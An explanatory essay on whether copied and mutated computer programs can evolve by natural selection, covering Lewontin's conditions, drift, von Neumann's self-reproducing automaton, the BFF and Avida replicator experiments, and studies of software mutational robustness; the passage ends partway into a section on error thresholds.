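# Can copied and altered software evolve by natural selection?

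## What copied programs need in order to evolve

A population evolves by natural selection when it changes because some members leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit whatever made the difference. Charles Darwin set out the idea in 1859 to explain how plants and animals came to have their features. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have since asked how far it applies beyond living things. Computer programs are an obvious candidate because they are easy to copy, the copies sometimes differ from the original, and some versions end up on far more machines than others. But not all such copying is evolution, and telling the cases apart requires a few concepts from biology.

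Suppose a company network has room for about a thousand copies of a small program. Every night, each copy sends a new copy of itself to ten other machines chosen at random, and on average one machine in ten accepts. The old copy then deletes itself, so the population stays at about a thousand. In ten of the copies, a copying error has changed one number in the code, so they contact eleven machines a night instead of ten.

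Evolution requires two things besides this difference between files. The copies that an altered program makes must also contact eleven machines, and contacting eleven machines must lead to more copies.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard requirements come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change.

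The fitness of a variant is the expected number of copies it leaves in the next generation, meaning the average over possible outcomes. If a firewall blocks a program half the time and the program otherwise places ten copies, its fitness is five. Heredity is the tendency of copies to resemble their source more than they resemble the rest of the population.

The network program stops evolving if any one condition fails. For example, if each machine checks the incoming file against a known fingerprint and rejects any file that does not match, all the copies are identical. The program may still spread from one machine to a million, but the makeup of the population does not change.

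Heredity fails if the program fetches a master version from a central server instead of copying its own file. An altered copy that contacts eleven machines places more copies than its neighbours do, but each new copy is the master version, which contacts ten. Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* (2014) describes the same situation in organisms. If a useful trait helps its bearers but does not pass to their offspring, there is no reason to expect the population to change.

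In the remaining case, the copying error changes a greeting that the program displays. Later copies inherit the new greeting, but both versions contact ten machines and do equally well. Biologists call such a change a neutral mutation. Its share of the population may rise or fall by chance, but selection doesn't favor either version.

Lewontin's wording requires fitness itself to be heritable. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith showed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that this is more than evolution needs. Suppose the network's administrator caps every program at ten contacts after the first night. The variant has already become more common that night because its copies inherit the number eleven, even though they do not inherit any advantage from it. Later versions of the list, including Lewontin's own, require only that the trait be heritable.

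Lewontin concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve". His conditions don't include genes, cells or DNA. Heritability requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, whatever the mechanism. He did not require scarcity either. A population of two bacterial strains with more broth than it can use still evolves if one strain divides faster, because that strain becomes a growing share of the population.

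Some biologists have doubted that anything inside a computer counts as evolution. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, quotes the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala: "Computers can give you only what you put in." Richard Lenski, who works on both bacteria and evolving programs, replies in the same article that the programs are both an instance of evolution and a model of it. The International Society for Artificial Life similarly points out that nobody regards evolution in plants as a simulation of evolution in animals. Ayala's worry is a serious objection to using programs to draw conclusions about living nature, but much less so to the claim that a population of programs can itself change by selection, because that claim depends only on whether the conditions for selection hold in the machine.

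### How fast a small advantage spreads

When the conditions do hold, simple arithmetic gives the speed of the change. Let q be the variant's share of the population, w1 its fitness and w2 the fitness of its rivals. Its share in the next generation, q', is

q' = q·w1 / (mean w), where mean w = q·w1 + (1 − q)·w2.

In the network example, the original program contacts ten machines and places 1.0 copies on average, while the variant contacts eleven and places 1.1. The variant starts at 1% of the population. Mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.001, so the variant's share after one night is 0.011 / 1.001, or just under 1.1%. The ratio of variant to original starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every night. After 24 nights the variant holds about 9% of the population. After 48 it holds about half, because 1.1^48 is about 97, and after about 96 it holds 99%. These shares depend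 only on the ratio of the two fitnesses, so they would be the same if the whole population were growing or shrinking.

According to the 2014 chapter, the formula assumes a large population, exact copying, no arrivals from outside, and parents that all reproduce at once and then disappear. Real programs seldom copy themselves at the same time. Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper describes two types that each split in two, one every day and the other every two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness, but the faster type multiplies by 2 each day and the slower one by about 1.4. Fitness comparisons between programs that run on their own schedules should therefore use copies per unit of time.

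Imperfect copying causes a different problem, because errors can undo what selection achieves. A more general formula, the Price equation, keeps the two effects apart:

change in the average of z = Cov(z, w) + E_w(Δz).

Here z is the trait, the number of machines contacted, and w is the number of copies an individual leaves, divided by the population average. The covariance term measures whether individuals with a high z leave more copies. The last term measures how far copies differ from their source, with more weight on sources that leave many copies. Consider four programs, two set to contact eleven machines and two set to contact ten. One program set to eleven leaves two exact copies, and the other leaves one copy, which an error changes to ten. One program set to ten leaves one exact copy, and the other leaves none. Selection changes the average by +0.25 and the copying error changes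 it by −0.25, so the average stays the same, and the new generation again has two programs of each kind. The 2014 chapter adapts a similar example from the philosopher Robert Brandon to show that variation, heredity and differences in fitness guarantee change only when nothing counteracts selection.

### Chance

Even a variant that spreads better on average can die out by chance while it is rare. On the night the first altered copy appears, it contacts eleven machines, each with a 90% chance of refusing it. The chance that all eleven refuse, which would eliminate the variant that night, is 0.9 to the eleventh power, or 31%. If the variant survives, it has perhaps one or two copies the next night and faces nearly the same risk. The probability that a line starting from one altered copy eventually dies out is about 81%. Starting from ten copies it is about 12%, and from a hundred it is negligible.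 Most improvements of this size therefore disappear before selection has much effect on them, but those that survive the early nights are fairly safe.

Biologists use the word drift for changes in a population that come from accidents of this kind. Drift can also spread a useless change to every copy. A new greeting in one of a thousand copies has about a one in a thousand chance of ending up in all of them, because every copy will eventually descend from one of the present thousand, and each is equally likely to be that one. In a network of ten machines, the chance would be one in ten. The exact definition of drift is disputed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Genetic Drift* records, but there is broad agreement that it is the chance element in population change.

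The spread of a version is therefore not, on its own, evidence of selection. Under Godfrey-Smith's test in the 2007 paper, the differences between variants must be part of the reason some leave more copies. In software, a change often spreads only because it is in the same file as another change that helps the program copy itself. If the copy that contacts eleven machines also happens to have a new greeting, both changes will spread together, but there is selection only for contacting eleven machines.

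### More and less Darwinian populations

A Darwinian population is a set of things that vary, pass on their differences when they reproduce, and reproduce at rates that depend on those differences. Godfrey-Smith developed the term in the 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* and argued that populations fit it to different degrees. Clear cases can build up new and useful structures over time, while marginal ones undergo something like selection but are unlikely to produce such structures.

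Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* places populations along several dimensions. O'Connor (2012) lists five: the fidelity of heredity, the abundance of variation, the strength of competition, the continuity of fitness, and the degree to which reproduction depends on intrinsic traits. The book's main diagram is based mostly on three of them.

Fidelity of heredity is how reliably copies resemble their source. If one in eleven of the variant's copies reverts to ten contacts, the variant places 1.1 copies on average, but only 1.0 keep the change, so it loses its advantage. At still higher error rates, improvements disappear faster than they accumulate, which biologists call error catastrophe.

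Continuity of fitness is high when small changes to an individual make small changes to its success. Raising a program's number of contacts from ten to eleven is such a change, but deleting a bracket from the same program may stop it from running at all. In a 2011 symposium on the book with Sterelny and Queller, Dennett says that when continuity is low, a population has no path of gradual improvement to follow and gets stuck with arrangements that work badly.

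Dependence on intrinsic traits is the degree to which a copy's success depends on its own features rather than its location. A program that a manufacturer installs on every new laptop will leave many copies, whatever its code is like. In a review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Pigliucci makes a similar point about popular songs, whose success owes much to a record company's distribution and advertising. When success depends almost entirely on location, the outcome is close to drift.

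Competition shows why it is useful to treat evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. Lewontin's two strains evolve even though they have plenty of broth and don't need to compete for it, but *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* follows Godfrey-Smith in treating competition over reproduction as a core attribute of the clear cases. These positions are compatible if Lewontin's is about the minimum that evolution requires and Godfrey-Smith's is about the full process.

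O'Connor doubts that anyone can measure a population's place on these scales. One population may have moderately continuous fitness throughout, while in another half of the possible changes have no effect and the other half have large ones. An average could give both the same score, though they would evolve quite differently. The second population is much like ordinary software, where an edit to a comment does nothing and an edit to an instruction may be fatal, so the objection is serious here. Godfrey-Smith answers that the scheme is a "heuristic device" and that a rating of high or low may be all it can offer. Such a rating is enough to show in which respect a population of programs falls short, but not to rank two populations by a single number.

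### Natural selection and breeding

Natural selection occurs when some variants reproduce more than others because they do better in their surroundings, without anyone choosing them. In artificial selection, or breeding, people choose which variants leave copies, either directly or through a test they wrote.

An administrator who goes through the thousand programs each morning and keeps the fastest is breeding them. The share formula still applies, but the administrator's preferences now set the fitnesses. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes similar experiments, in which a scoring rule called the fitness function determines which programs become parents, for example the controllers whose robots walk farthest. It contrasts these with experiments that set no target and leave programs to compete for processor time and storage.

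Godfrey-Smith remarked in 2007 that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, since both processes meet the same conditions. The distinction matters more for software. Boudry and Friederich (2024) argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution becomes less clearly Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it from above, which makes control over reproduction another matter of degree.

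### Code and behaviour

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype from its phenotype. *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026) describes the genotype as a type defined by a set of hereditary constituents, and the phenotype as a set of characteristics. For a program, the natural counterparts are its code and its behaviour. Copying passes on the code, and its success depends on the program's behaviour.

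In *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017) measured how genotype relates to phenotype in Avida, an experimental environment where programs mutate, compete and, when run, write working copies of themselves. Each genotype was a string of 100 instructions from a set of 26, which allows about 3 × 10^141 different programs. The phenotype was the set of logic functions a program could compute, out of nine, which allows 512 phenotypes. For each phenotype, the team found programs that shared it but differed at all 100 positions. This is possible because the effect of an instruction depends on the instructions around it.

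The correspondence with biology is loose in other ways too. An animal's genes produce its body through a long process of development, which has itself evolved. Avida has no such process. Christoph Adami, the physicist who developed it, told O'Neill that "we go right from sequence to function". People designed the rules that turn Avida's code into behaviour, as they did for every programming language. Identical code can also behave differently on two machines, if one has a stricter firewall or an older version of some shared component. Such a difference affects how many copies a program leaves, but the program doesn't carry it to the next machine.

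The number of files or lines that differ between programs is a poor measure of the variation available to selection. A better measure is functional variation, which means differences in what programs do rather than in how their code looks. Only functional differences that are copied along with the program can accumulate over generations.

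## How programs come to copy themselves

Selection can act on programs only once they leave copies, and programs differ in how much of the copying they do themselves. When someone copies a spreadsheet to another disk, the spreadsheet supplies only the bytes, and the operating system does the reading and writing. Similarly, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner and copier that reproduce a printed page are not part of the page. Godfrey-Smith calls this scaffolded reproduction. *Gender as a historical kind* applies the term to anything whose reproduction relies heavily on outside machinery, such as the novel *War and Peace*.

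The small network program that contacts ten machines a night does more of the copying itself. Its own code starts the process, picks the machines and sends the file, but it still needs an operating system to read the disk, a network to carry the data, and a machine at the other end that will run what arrives. Programs in Avida also copy themselves with help from their surroundings. They run one instruction to set aside memory for an offspring, run another repeatedly to copy their code into it one instruction at a time, and run a third to split the offspring off.

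Programming languages vary widely in how much they help programs copy themselves. *From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) describes a hypothetical language in which one letter means "replicate the entire sequence it is in". Self-replicating programs would be very easy to find in that language, because it would handle nearly all of the copying.

The most self-contained program carries the whole copying procedure, including the means of building a new machine out of simple parts. It still depends on its surroundings for the parts and for the rules by which they fit together. According to *Constructor theory of life*, an organism's recipe for itself can likewise leave out any step that happens spontaneously in nature. How much a program itself contributes to copying therefore depends on what counts as a simple part. Lewontin's conditions do not depend on where the copying machinery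 is, so a population of any of these programs could evolve. But the machinery's location affects who controls reproduction and how likely copying is to start by accident.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out a complete copying procedure in the late 1940s. He wanted to know how a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. Factory tools are usually more complicated than the things they make, yet simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants. His solution appears in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited from von Neumann's lectures and an unfinished manuscript.

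The machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. It has three working units and a description:

- The constructor (A) reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier (B) turns one description into two, without acting on the instructions in it.
- The controller (C) switches the constructor and copier on in the right order, then joins or separates the finished pieces.
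- The description, written φ(X) for a machine X, is a chain of parts that encodes the steps for building X, much like a punched tape.

Suppose the description, φ(A + B + C), covers the constructor, copier and controller together. The controller first makes the copier duplicate the description. The constructor then builds a new A + B + C from one of the two descriptions. The controller attaches the remaining description to the new machine and separates both from the parent. The offspring has everything its parent started with, so it can repeat the process. Burks adds that the parent is left without a description unless the copier makes three instead of two.

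Von Neumann's scheme uses the same tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it as a string of symbols without interpreting it. The tape only has to describe the machine, because the copier provides the offspring's tape. If the tape also had to describe itself, it would need a description of that description, and so on without end.

Programmers use the same trick to write a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Here is one in the language Python:

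`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text inside the quotation marks describes the whole line but has a gap, marked `%r`, where the text itself belongs. The last command fills the gap with the text and prints the result, which is the original line. The text thus serves once as a template and once as material to insert. Zhang and colleagues match the parts of a similar quine to von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller. A quine does not reproduce by itself, because something else has to save the printed text and run it.

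Using the tape twice also determines which changes are inherited. Von Neumann added an arbitrary extra device, D, to the machine and its description. Suppose D is a lamp and the tape specifies a red one. If an accident turns the parent's lamp blue, the constructor still follows the unaltered tape, and the offspring gets a red lamp. If the accident alters the tape instead, the parent's lamp stays red, but the offspring gets a blue lamp and a copy of the altered tape, so its own offspring will have blue lamps too.

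Changes elsewhere usually end the lineage. A damaged controller may fail to start the copier at the right moment, so the machine cannot reproduce properly. An error in the part of the tape that describes the controller leaves the parent working but makes its offspring sterile. A damaged copier could miscopy the tape, and later generations would then inherit the error on the tape but not the damage to the copier.

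In an ordinary computer, the stored file corresponds to the tape and the running program to the machine. If someone changes the network program's number of contacts from ten to eleven in working memory, but the program then sends out its file from the disk, the new copies will still contact ten machines.

Von Neumann did not want to count growing crystals as self-reproducing, so he proposed that self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* stresses that he was looking for the logic of machines that can evolve, and that he knew mere copying could be done more simply.

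Von Neumann guessed that a machine able to make others as complex as itself would need millions of simple parts. He later worked on a version for a grid of cells with 29 possible states each, where one machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 cells, according to Taylor and Dorin's history *From Idea to Reality*. No computer of the time could run it. Pesavento (1995) presented the first working version, somewhat simplified, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. Nobody would expect a machine that large to form by chance, and von Neumann did not try to explain how the first self-reproducing machine might arise.

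### Self-copying that nobody designed

Natural selection cannot explain the first replicator, because selection can act only once there are copies. Chance or some other process has to produce it.

A system that can carry out any computation does not necessarily allow programs to copy themselves. A program also needs somewhere to write its copy, and the copy has to be able to run. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours. They constructed one in which moving "heads" write on the cells and can carry out any computation. A head stops permanently when it comes close to another head or enters a cell that another head has marked. The heads cannot pass information to one another, and the team proved that no active pattern in this system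 can keep multiplying.

Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first computer experiments with self-copying in 1953. He filled a row of memory locations with numbers, under rules that let a number copy itself only if there was another number in a particular place nearby. Groups of numbers that he had not designed formed and reproduced together, but he had built the copying of single numbers into the rules. Avida's designers wrote their first replicator by hand because they assumed that one would never arise by chance.

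In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started from random bytes. Their main language was an extension of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language with eight commands. They replaced its input and output commands with ones that copy a byte from one place to another, and named this family of languages BFF.

A BFF program is a strip of 64 bytes. Of the 256 possible byte values, ten are instructions, zero ends loops, and the rest do nothing when the computer reaches them. Two pointers, called heads, mark positions on the strip. The instructions move either head left or right, raise or lower the byte under the first head by one, copy a byte from either head's position to the other's, and open or close a loop. Code and data share the strip, so a program can overwrite itself.

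Each run started with a "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long. In every round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random and joined each pair into a strip of 128 bytes. It ran each strip from the beginning for at most 8,192 steps, then cut it back into two programs and returned both to the soup. In the standard runs, bytes also mutated at random at a rate of 0.024%. The number of programs never changed, and the experiment did not reward programs for copying themselves or for anything else.

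One replicator that arose this way, with its idle bytes blanked out, begins `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same characters in reverse order. The whole strip is a palindrome. Both heads start at the first byte, and the work happens in the inner loop, `[{.>]`:

1. `{` moves the write head one step left. From the first byte, this takes it round to the last byte of the joined strip, at the far end of the other program.
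2. `.` copies the byte under the read head to the position of the write head.
3. `>` moves the read head one step right.
4. `]` returns to the start of the loop, unless the byte under the read head is zero.

After 64 passes, the read head has crossed the replicator from left to right, and the write head has filled the other program from right to left. The copy is backwards, but it is identical to the original because the replicator is a palindrome. When the computer cuts the strip in half, both halves are replicators.

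The other program's contents did not matter, because the replicator's code ran first and overwrote them. If the replicator had been second, the other program would have run first and might have destroyed it. The loop can be this short because the experimenters' software provides a neighbour to overwrite and cuts the strip in exactly the right place.

The team detected takeovers by measuring how much a compression program could shrink the soup beyond what the frequencies of single bytes would allow. This works because many copies of one program compress very well, while random bytes hardly compress at all. Of 1,000 standard runs, 40% showed a takeover within 16,000 epochs.

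The team then asked whether the replicators had been there from the start. Replicators took over in 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted only 128 epochs. When the researchers planted one hand-written replicator in each soup, replicators took over in 22% of runs of the same length. If replicators that occur by chance spread about as well as the planted one, probably only 1% or 2% of the random soups contained one at the start, which is far too few to account for takeovers in 40% of the long runs.

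Even with no random mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings, replicators took over in about half of the runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

Replicators also appeared in a version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, and they took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. They appeared in simulations of the Z80, a real processor, where programs that copied themselves through the processor's stack were later replaced by programs that used its block-copy instructions. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a related system in which replicators also came to solve mathematical tasks.

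The exception was SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. The shortest replicator the team could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but random soups in both versions stayed almost uniformly random even after billions of executions. Replicators that the team planted in the soups spread quickly and often took over. The obstacle in SUBLEQ is therefore getting the first replicator, because a much longer piece of working code has to arise by chance than in the other languages, although the team expects that length is not the only factor.

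### Finding a replicator and taking over

The 2024 measurements could miss replicators that appeared and then died out, because compression only reveals a replicator once it has filled the soup. The runs without mutation also don't show whether interaction is a good way of finding replicators, since it may find them only because it makes so many attempts. Every execution can change bytes, and 131,072 programs over 16,000 epochs give about two billion chances to produce a replicator.

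Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, separated the two. Versari and Agüera y Arcas worked on both papers. The new team built a detector that recognises a single replicator. It joins a candidate program to random bytes, runs the pair, then joins the resulting second half to new random bytes. It does this five times, and repeats the whole chain from the start several times. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 byte positions come out consistently across the chains. The threshold allows for idle bytes that a working replicator need not copy.

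With the detector, the team could count how many programs each method had to test, on average, before the first replicator turned up.

| Source of new programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
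| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program length apart, so the copy lines up with the original.

Letting programs interact was about six times as efficient as uniform random sampling. But once the researchers adjusted the mix of bytes, random sampling was faster, even though the sampled programs never interacted.

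Sampling whole new programs changes far more bytes at a time than interaction does, so the team also tried gradual mutation, changing each byte with a probability of 1 in 100 per round, close to the rate in an interacting soup. When all byte values were equally likely, mutation took 440 million programs, nearly ninety times as many as interaction. When half of the new bytes were instructions, it took 4.1 million, slightly fewer than interaction.

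The result thus depends heavily on the mix of bytes. Interacting programs shift the mix in a useful direction without anyone specifying which bytes are instructions, which is an advantage over uniform mutation. But the advantage is modest if a coin toss between instructions and other bytes does better, though the coin toss requires someone who knows the language.

Adami and LaBar had found a similar effect in Avida. They express the chance that a random program can replicate as

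P = D^(−I),

where D is the number of different instructions and I is the information that replication requires, measured in instructions. With Avida's 26 instructions, 58 of a billion random programs of length 15 could replicate, which gives I ≈ 5.1. A random program therefore replicates about as often as it would if five particular positions had to be right and the other ten did not matter. When Adami and LaBar drew instructions in the proportions found in those 58 replicators, a billion tries produced 14,495, about 250 times as many. The proportions have to suit the task. Leaving out the instruction that splits off the offspring, for example, would also make the mix less uniform, but no program could then replicate.

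Knierim and colleagues also tested whether BFF replicators must be built from smaller pieces assembled by earlier copying. They cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits short of blocking all copying, but they could no longer take over the soup. Even when all copying was blocked, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, a replicator appeared in 40% of runs within 50 million epochs.

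The experiments still support the main observation of 2024, that random programs able to overwrite each other begin to copy themselves without a designer or scoring rule, and that their copies then fill the soup. This takeover requires interaction, because a program that never touches another cannot replace it. Interaction can also produce the first replicator without any mutation. But the experiments no longer support the idea that interaction is an especially powerful way of finding replicators, or that replicators need to build up from simpler copied parts.

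### Whether every replicator can evolve

A program that copies itself might still be unable to evolve, for instance if every change to it stops the copying. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, looked for such programs in Avida. They generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths. They counted a program as a replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce, because many programs divided once into two that could not. They found 6 replicators with 8 instructions, 58 with 15 and 106 with 30. The total of 170 in three billion is about one in 18 million, which is of the same order as the rate from uniform sampling in BFF, although the languages and tests differ.

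They then let each replicator evolve for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600, where the only advantage came from copying faster. Most replicators more than doubled their fitness. About 3% did not, and the team called these evolutionarily sterile. The label is a little strong, since it would also cover a replicator whose fitness rose by 90%.

In a second test, programs gained extra processing time by computing logic functions. Each of the 58 replicators of length 15 evolved at least one function in at least one of ten runs. The standard hand-written ancestor did worst, evolving a function in only one run.

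Many of the random replicators copied themselves inaccurately. None of those with 15 or 30 instructions could reproduce itself exactly, even when the researchers switched mutation off, and their offspring were mostly shorter than they were. LaBar and colleagues call them proto-replicators because their faulty copying can produce programs that copy themselves exactly. Evolution can therefore start more easily, since the first program does not have to be a perfect replicator.

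In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion possible Avida programs with eight instructions, instead of sampling them, and found 914 replicators. No shorter program can replicate. Von Neumann's estimate of millions of parts is much higher partly because his parts were objects such as switches and girders, whereas a single Avida instruction can set aside the memory for a whole offspring.

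The 914 replicators belong to two classes, which use different instructions to loop back and continue copying. Substituting one instruction at a time cannot turn a replicator of one class into one of the other without producing a program that cannot replicate along the way. Almost all of the replicators could evolve higher fitness, but one class improved much more. Its members grew longer and evolved new logic functions, while members of the other class rarely or never did.

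How much this matters depends on how often replicators appear. If they are rare, the first one may determine what its descendants can become. To see what happens when they are common, the team put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into the same population and repeated the experiment 200 times. In 131 of those runs, the most common program descended from one of the same three replicators. All three were among the fittest at the start and belonged to the class that evolves more readily. C G and colleagues caution that this need not happen in general, because the replicators that copy fastest at first could also have the least room to improve.

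## Which changes to a program can be inherited

A change to a program's file reaches later generations only if the changed program can still make copies. Computer scientists have generally assumed that randomly changed programs cannot, since one wrong character can stop an ordinary program from running. The biologist Thomas Ray, who built an early system of evolving programs called Tierra, agreed that this was true of real computers. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he called their machine code "brittle" because hardly any of the possible programs work, and almost any mutation will break one that does. He added that computer viruses and worms can copy themselves but "fortunately" cannot evolve.

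The objection assumes that almost every random change to a program breaks it, that a population cannot improve if so, and that programs have no other source of new variants. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the programming language, how accurately programs copy themselves, and who or what makes the changes.

### Why some languages break more easily than others

Redcode, the language of a computer game in which programs try to shut each other down, is close to the worst case for evolution. In 1990 Steen Rasmussen set up a world of self-copying redcode programs with a faulty copying instruction that sometimes wrote a random instruction instead. Ofria and Wilke report in *Avida* that the programs soon copied code into one another until none could reproduce. In *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002) tested redcode without this problem, using the Avida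 software, where programs cannot overwrite each other. Over 99.7% of mutations in the working parts of the code were harmful, and nearly all the others had no effect. In 100 trials of at least 2,000 generations each, no beneficial mutation appeared after generation 70.

Ray blamed the numbers inside the instructions. Redcode has only about ten operations, but most of them come with one or two numbers, usually addresses in memory. Counting each combination of operation and numbers as a separate instruction gives about 10^11 instructions, so a random change rarely produces a sensible one. Numeric addresses also become wrong when code moves. Suppose a program's 30th instruction is "jump to instruction 12", where the copying loop begins. If a mutation inserts an instruction near the start, the loop begins at 13, but the jump still goes to 12.

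Tierra's language has 32 instructions, one for every possible pattern of five bits, and none of them contains a number. A jump instruction is followed by a short template made of two kinds of do-nothing instruction, such as 0001, and the computer searches in both directions for the nearest complementary template, 1110. The jump still reaches its target if a mutation inserts code along the way. If there is no match, the computer ignores the jump and carries on. Ray took the idea from molecules, which come together by matching shapes. Ofria and Wilke compare templates to the labels that programmers use to mark places in their code.

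Avida's language also separates operations from their arguments, the values or storage places they act on. In Tierra, "add one to register A" is a single instruction. In Avida, `inc` adds one to a default register, and a marker after it can select a different register. A mutation can therefore change the marker without changing the operation. Any sequence of instructions is legal, though it may not do anything useful.

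Programs in Ray's first language evolved at the first attempt, so he could not tell which features of the language mattered. He wrote in *The Genetic Language* (1995) that "nothing was learned about evolvability, because only one language was tested". Ofria and colleagues therefore compared five instruction sets in Avida, with 100 runs of each. Programs without templates adapted poorly and rarely changed length. They also had to start from a different ancestor, with its length written into the code as a number, which may explain part of the difference. Programs also did worse with a set of 84 instructions than with the standard 28, probably because a smaller share of random substitutions was useful.

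Programs also differed in how they measured their own length, which they need to know before they can reserve memory for an offspring. The standard ancestor searches for a template at its end, so it measures its length correctly even after a mutation has made it longer. In 44.5% of the standard runs, evolution soon replaced this search with a shortcut, typically finding the copying loop and doubling the distance to it. The shortcut speeds up copying, so selection favours it, but it is correct for only one length. Later descendants then had difficulty growing, which made it harder for them to acquire new functions. When the rule was changed so that templates matched identical templates instead of complementary ones, the shortcut evolved that early in only 3% of runs.

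Small design choices can have large effects, but most may not prevent programs from evolving. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) cites earlier tests in Avida as showing that digital evolution is "surprisingly robust to poor design decisions".

Even in a good language, some programs are fragile. The hand-written ancestor in the 2002 experiments tolerated only about 0.5% of single mutations. Its descendants tolerated many more, partly because they had grown longer and carried code that did nothing.

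*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) puts the share of mutations that leave a working program at between several percent and tens of percent for evolvable languages in general, and at fractions of a percent for x86, the machine code of most personal computers. *Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2010) estimates 11.5% for x86 and 42.4% for a language with separate arguments. Sperl compared how densely mutations that had survived several hundred generations occurred in working code and in unused padding, where any mutation is harmless. Sperl's x86 estimate rests on only ten mutations. For the other language, Sperl gives two densities for the padding, and the one not used in the estimate would raise it to about 63%. Both papers put the share lower for x86, but their x86 figures differ more than tenfold.

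### Neutral mutations in ordinary programs

Evidence from ordinary software looks quite different. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, took 22 programs, from sorting routines of about 30 lines to web servers and compression tools. They made one random change at a time, copying, deleting or swapping whole statements of source code or whole assembly instructions. A mutation counted as neutral if the program still compiled and passed all of its tests:

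mutational robustness = mutants that compile and pass / all mutants.

On average, 36.8% of mutations were neutral, and the share was at least 21.2% in every program. The team saw this as refuting the "folk wisdom" that software is brittle.

Much of the gap between this result and the x86 figures probably comes from the kind of mutation, because a program that breaks easily when single bits change can still be fairly robust to changes in whole instructions. Flipping a bit in x86 code can turn one instruction into another of a different length, so that the processor misreads the bytes after it. Schulte and colleagues only moved around complete instructions that already worked somewhere in the same program. Their assembly code also marked jump targets with labels, and the computer worked out the numeric addresses after the mutation, so inserting an instruction did not misdirect the jumps, much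 as in Tierra.

The share of mutations that pass also depends on the tests, but even with thorough tests it averaged more than a quarter. A change to code that no test runs would always pass, so the team mutated only code that the tests did run. Even so, when a sorting program only had to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of mutations passed. With thorough tests, an average of 26.7% passed in the sorting programs and 29.8% in a set of benchmark programs with thousands of tests each. In the larger real-world programs, whose tests ran less than 40% of the code on average, 43.7% passed.

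The team manually examined 35 neutral mutations in a sorting program. All 35 variants still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that never affected the result, and six did extra or redundant work. The rest included one that had lost an optimisation.

Some of these changes would not be neutral in a population of self-copying programs. A variant that does redundant work passes the same tests but takes longer, so it would leave fewer copies where programs compete for processor time. The 22 programs also did not have to copy themselves. The 36.8% measures how often a mutated program still passed its tests, so it probably overstates how often a mutation would leave a self-copying program's fitness unchanged.

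Neutral changes can accumulate. Starting from a sorting program of about 175 lines of assembly code, Schulte and colleagues repeatedly applied random mutations and discarded every variant that failed a test. They ended with working programs 250 mutations away from the original. These programs also tolerated further mutations better, though the improvement was smaller when the team kept them from growing.

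A neutral change can become useful when the program's environment changes. The team planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed its existing tests, which did not detect the bugs. New tests showed that at least one variant avoided each of 12 of the 55 bugs. Most of these repairs were in a different part of the program from the bug. Nobody had selected the variants for avoiding these bugs, but if the bugs had started to matter, selection could have favored the variants that avoided them.

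### How many errors a lineage can survive

Whether a population survives its mutations depends on how often they occur and how many are harmful. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) explain the limit on the mutation rate by comparing how many copies of its own type each variant leaves. Suppose a superior program has L instructions and copying gets each instruction wrong with probability u. The chance that a copy contains no errors is then (1 − u)^L.

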